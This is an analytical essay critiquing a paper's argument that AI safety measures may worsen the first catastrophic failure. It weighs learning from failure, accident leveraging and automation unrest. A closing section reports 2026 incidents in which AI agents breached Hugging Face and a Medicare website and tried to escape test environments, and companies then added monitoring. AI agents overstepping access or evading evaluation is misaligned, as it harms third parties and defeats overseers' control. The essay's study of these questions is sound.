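The balance between attack and defence may be shifting too. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That rise came soon afterwards. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A few months of reports can't show whether this is temporary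 or lasting.

The NCSC issued a stronger warning on 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and the NCSC wanted organisations to patch their software within hours. Its reassurance in November covered only attacks up to then and may not hold for attacks by more capable systems. The attacks it had seen were also nothing like an event that kills 10,000 people, so they are weak evidence about how well mitigation would work at that scale.

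## Holism: judging safety by its consequences overall

Holism is the view that people should judge a safety measure by all its consequences, not only by how bad the first failure is. Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they think the world may still go better overall. Cappelen and colleagues describe three forms of the view, which can be combined. One appeals to what people learn from failures, another to AI's benefits, and the third to the lives that safety measures can save before an unavoidable catastrophe.

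The paper classifies Holists as rejecting the Comparison Premise, but they can accept it. They deny the Getting Worse Premise, which claims both that more power makes the first failure worse and that a worse first failure makes the world worse. Mitigators reject the first claim, and Holists the second. The climbing story gives the second claim little support, because the climber falls only once and nothing else is at stake. A footnote mentions an exception, in which a high fall inspires the climber's mother to save hundreds of other climbers.

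### Learning from failure

Learning Holists think a severe first AI failure might reveal weaknesses that a mild one would leave hidden, and so help people prevent later failures. Similarly, a climber who slips from a few feet up may learn little, whereas one who breaks an ankle has to face the risks and change how she climbs. This argument is an awkward defence of safety work because it counts the severity of the first disaster as a point in favour of that work.

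Cappelen and colleagues answer that their argument applies to every climb. If chalk makes one climb end worse, it makes each later climb end worse too, and the extra harm adds up.

That is right if the climbs are independent, but the Learning Holist says they aren't. In the earlier worked example, the safety measure raised the harm of the first failure from 16 to 100. Suppose a second failure is possible at power 20, with a harm of 400. If its chance is 90% after the mild first failure and 60% after the severe one, the total expected harm is 376 without the measure and 340 with it. The measure is worthwhile if the chance of a second failure is at least 21 percentage points lower after the severe failure than after the mild one. If the second failure would have a harm of 10,000, a difference of 0.84 points is enough. Steeply growing danger therefore strengthens the Learning Holist's case,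 though it made Optimism hard to defend.

The Holist still has to show that people learn more from severe failures than from mild ones. A mild failure in year 4 gives people six more years to apply its lessons than a severe one in year 10. People can also learn from events that harm nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that other security-critical sectors count near misses as incidents, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that takes incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation as a model for AI. If people learn well from near misses, they don't need a mild or severe disaster to learn from. That weakens Learning Holism but strengthens the case for safety, since a measure that turns a disaster into a near miss lets people learn the lesson without the harm.

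The paper also applies its three features to learning. Organisations may absorb lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. More incidents mean more chances of a catastrophe, even if safety is gradually improving, and interactions between many changing systems may upset the balance in unexpected ways. These are good reasons to doubt that learning will prevent every later failure, but the Learning Holist needs only enough learning to make up for the worse first failure.

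Someone might hope that the first failure with safety measures would be bad enough to end all climbing forever, while a milder fall would not. Cappelen and colleagues call this "somewhat naive" but admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Net-positive Holists think AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. A climber might accept a high risk of death for what her climb would achieve and the people it would inspire. Similarly, AI might cure terrible illnesses, avert a nuclear disaster or, in another of the paper's examples, fight off an alien invasion before it destroyed us.

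The authors reply that this calculation is too speculative, because it requires great confidence about how valuable AI's good effects would be and how horrible the final catastrophe would be. They match each possible benefit with a possible harm. For example, an AI that could cure cancer could also create a deadly virus, and one that gave us longer lives could make those lives miserable. They have no strong views about whether the benefits would outweigh the harms, but they think it dangerous to gamble on it.

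Matching benefits with harms doesn't show that the two are equally likely. Uncertainty about AI's benefits also weakens the argument against safety work, because the Getting Worse Premise is about how bad the world will be, which depends partly on those benefits. In the worked example, the safety measure delays the first failure by six years and adds 84 units of harm. If AI's benefits would stop at the first failure, the measure is worthwhile as long as they exceed 14 units a year. Without knowing whether they do, nobody can say whether the measure makes things worse overall. Withholding it is also a gamble, because it accepts an earlier disaster to avoid a larger one whose size people can only guess.

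The authors could count only the direct harm of failures, but then their conclusion would not follow, because the fourth premise is that we should avoid making things worse overall. They could also point out that their exemption for air travel relies on a long record of benefits and crashes, while nobody has any experience of extremely powerful AI. This lack of experience is a fair reason for caution about the benefits, but equally about the harms.

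Net-positive Holists need to show that the benefits depend on the safety measure, not just that AI is beneficial. If people went back to using AI soon after an early failure, the measure would add much less than six years of benefits.

### Past the point of no return

The third form of Holism starts from a catastrophe that nobody can prevent. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save the village but not the town or the city.

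| | Deaths in the first attack | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| You do not save the village | 2,000 | 432,000 |
| You save the village | 30,000 | 430,000 |

Saving the village makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, but 2,000 more people survive. The authors agree that you should save it, and that ranking your options by how bad the first attack is would be a mistake here. But the careful version of the Getting Worse Premise is true only if ranking options by how bad the first failure is gives the same order as ranking them by overall badness, so this case is a counterexample.

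Another problem is that an attack killing 2,000 people falls short of the 10,000 deaths in the paper's suggested definition of failure. On that definition, the attack on the town is the first failure whether or not you save the village, so the anti-safety argument gives no reason to let the villagers die. It also gives no reason to oppose AI safety measures that prevent only smaller accidents and don't affect when the first large one happens.

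The main reply is that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. We cannot be sure of a final AI catastrophe, because a superintelligent system might ignore us as we mostly ignore ants. (If it did, it might never kill 10,000 people either, so this example also gives some reason to doubt the Certain Failure Premise.) We also cannot be sure that the disasters are independent, because the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. If the chance that this would save the town is above 1 in 15, letting the village be destroyed lowers the expected number of deaths.

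This reply depends on one disaster changing the odds of the next. The authors set that possibility aside when they told the Learning Holist that their argument repeats for each climb, so they can't consistently rely on it here.

They also argue that safety could bring the final catastrophe forward. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and developers will build dangerous systems sooner. This could easily outweigh the lives saved along the way. If each of the 2,000 villagers would live for another 40 years, saving them preserves 80,000 years of life. Humanity would lose as much if all 8 billion people died about five minutes earlier.

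In a footnote to *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues say that if humanity is doomed, we should try to make the time before the end longer. A measure that postpones the end is therefore good in this situation, even though postponement counted against safety in the original argument. Whether a particular measure helps depends on whether it delays the catastrophe more than it speeds up development. Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate either effect, but they concede that the net impact of safety here is "a complicated matter that requires careful holistic consideration", which is close to what Holists have been asking for.

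### Accidents as a route to a ban

*AI Survival Stories* develops the idea that disasters change what people do next, but uses it to argue against some safety work. In its "Crucial Scenario", safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt AI development. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity.

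The Learning Holist values safety measures because they make the first failure severe enough to teach people something. In the Crucial Scenario, safety measures prevent the failure people would have learned from, and nobody survives the next one. A useful disaster would have to be large enough to alarm people but small enough for them to survive. Cappelen and colleagues add that small accidents are likely but probably wouldn't lead to a ban, and that larger accidents, which are more likely to lead to one, are less likely to happen.

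They think the accident must also clearly be the fault of an AI system and must not look easy to prevent by adjusting that system. Otherwise people will blame human error or fix the particular fault. A near-accident might do if it frightened people enough.

The historical examples are mixed. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which injured nobody but greatly discouraged reactor construction in the United States. But car accidents kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about 7 million, and neither has led to a general ban. Where accidents did hold back a technology, the effect has not lasted anything like the thousands of years that the paper considers.

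The paper concludes that preventing accidents has a hidden drawback, because it may make a ban less likely. If we count only deaths, lowering the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000 would outweigh the destruction of the small city, assuming it has 100,000 people. But nobody can estimate such a small change in probability, or even be sure of its direction. A destroyed city might lead rival governments to race for more powerful AI instead of banning it.

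Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let any given accident happen, since preventing it may hardly affect the chance of a ban and would certainly avoid the direct harm. They recommend a different kind of work, called accident leveraging, which uses an accident or near-accident that has already happened to win a ban on research into potentially dangerous AI. They suggest that supporters of this approach should hold the whole industry responsible, not just a few bad actors. Supporters may also have reason to prefer laws that make developers pay for damage over laws that require a licence before release.

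### Using unrest over automation instead

Sterri and Skjelbred object that accident leveraging is ethically doubtful if it makes serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one might come too late. Worst of all, there might be no warning, because an AI system could appear to share human goals until it was powerful enough to act against them.

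Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unrest over automation instead. Rapid job losses would be hard to dismiss as a glitch, and could bring labour unions and many businesses into an international movement to ban advanced AI research. Gradual losses might not have this effect, because workers would have time to find new jobs and governments could calm them with small concessions. They therefore suggest that, in the short run, supporters of a ban might favour faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects.

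Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that this plan has serious risks. Unemployment could make more skilled people willing to misuse AI, and it could also help authoritarian movements and make nuclear war more likely. Campaigners who had encouraged automation would find it hard to lead the revolt against it, so Sterri and Skjelbred think different groups would have to do the two jobs. They leave open whether such a plan could stay secret. They consider it less objectionable than accident leveraging, because society usually permits firms to replace workers with machines.

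Cappelen and colleagues reply that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, which typically involves someone who is expected to help and knows they could have prevented the harm. They accept that leveraging might still raise the probability of accidents. This defence works for a campaigner who responds to an accident nobody saw coming. It works less well for a government that chooses liability over licensing partly because licensing would prevent too many accidents, since we expect governments to protect people.

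They have doubts about the automation strategy. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an entire field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. One partial success is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. A ban in one region would also give other countries an economic advantage, and unhappy workers in the United States have little influence over policy in China. Finally, the more widely people use AI, the harder it becomes to give up. Faster automation could therefore strengthen support for a ban while making one less practical, and neither side can measure which effect is larger.

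### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 offer a test of how people learn from small failures, though none was nearly deadly enough to meet the paper's suggested definition of a failure.

In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The company then moved to isolate its tests better, restrict their internet access and add monitoring, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

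Anthropic also changed its practices after its own incidents. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. Companies can evidently learn from much smaller failures than the Learning Holist has in mind.

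California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is closer to accident leveraging but falls well short of a ban. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security. *AI Survival Stories* predicted that people would emphasize human error in this way.

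OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A supporter of accident leveraging could agree and conclude that the state should hold the whole industry responsible.

Learning also depends on people finding out what happened. According to Xinhua, California says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

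Australia shows how long this can take. An OpenAI agent breached a government website for Medicare statistics on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later dates:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, which noticed the message the next day.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the Prime Minister's office, about three months after the breach.
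- In 2027, the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including for companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the breach. A minor incident can therefore lead to substantial reform, which counts against the idea that people learn only from severe ones. But Moonshot and Anthropic had both released more capable models by the end of November, months before Australia could have its new law, and Bottlenecking would lead us to expect this kind of delay.

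International action has been weaker. In September, AI executives signed an accord that *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) describes as "morally binding". In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms but sets no deadlines (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement.

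These responses fit the claim in *AI Survival Stories* that small accidents rarely lead to bans. They cannot show whether a larger accident would, or whether it would teach people enough to justify the harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how a warning shot can lead to useful change, and suggests studying historical cases.
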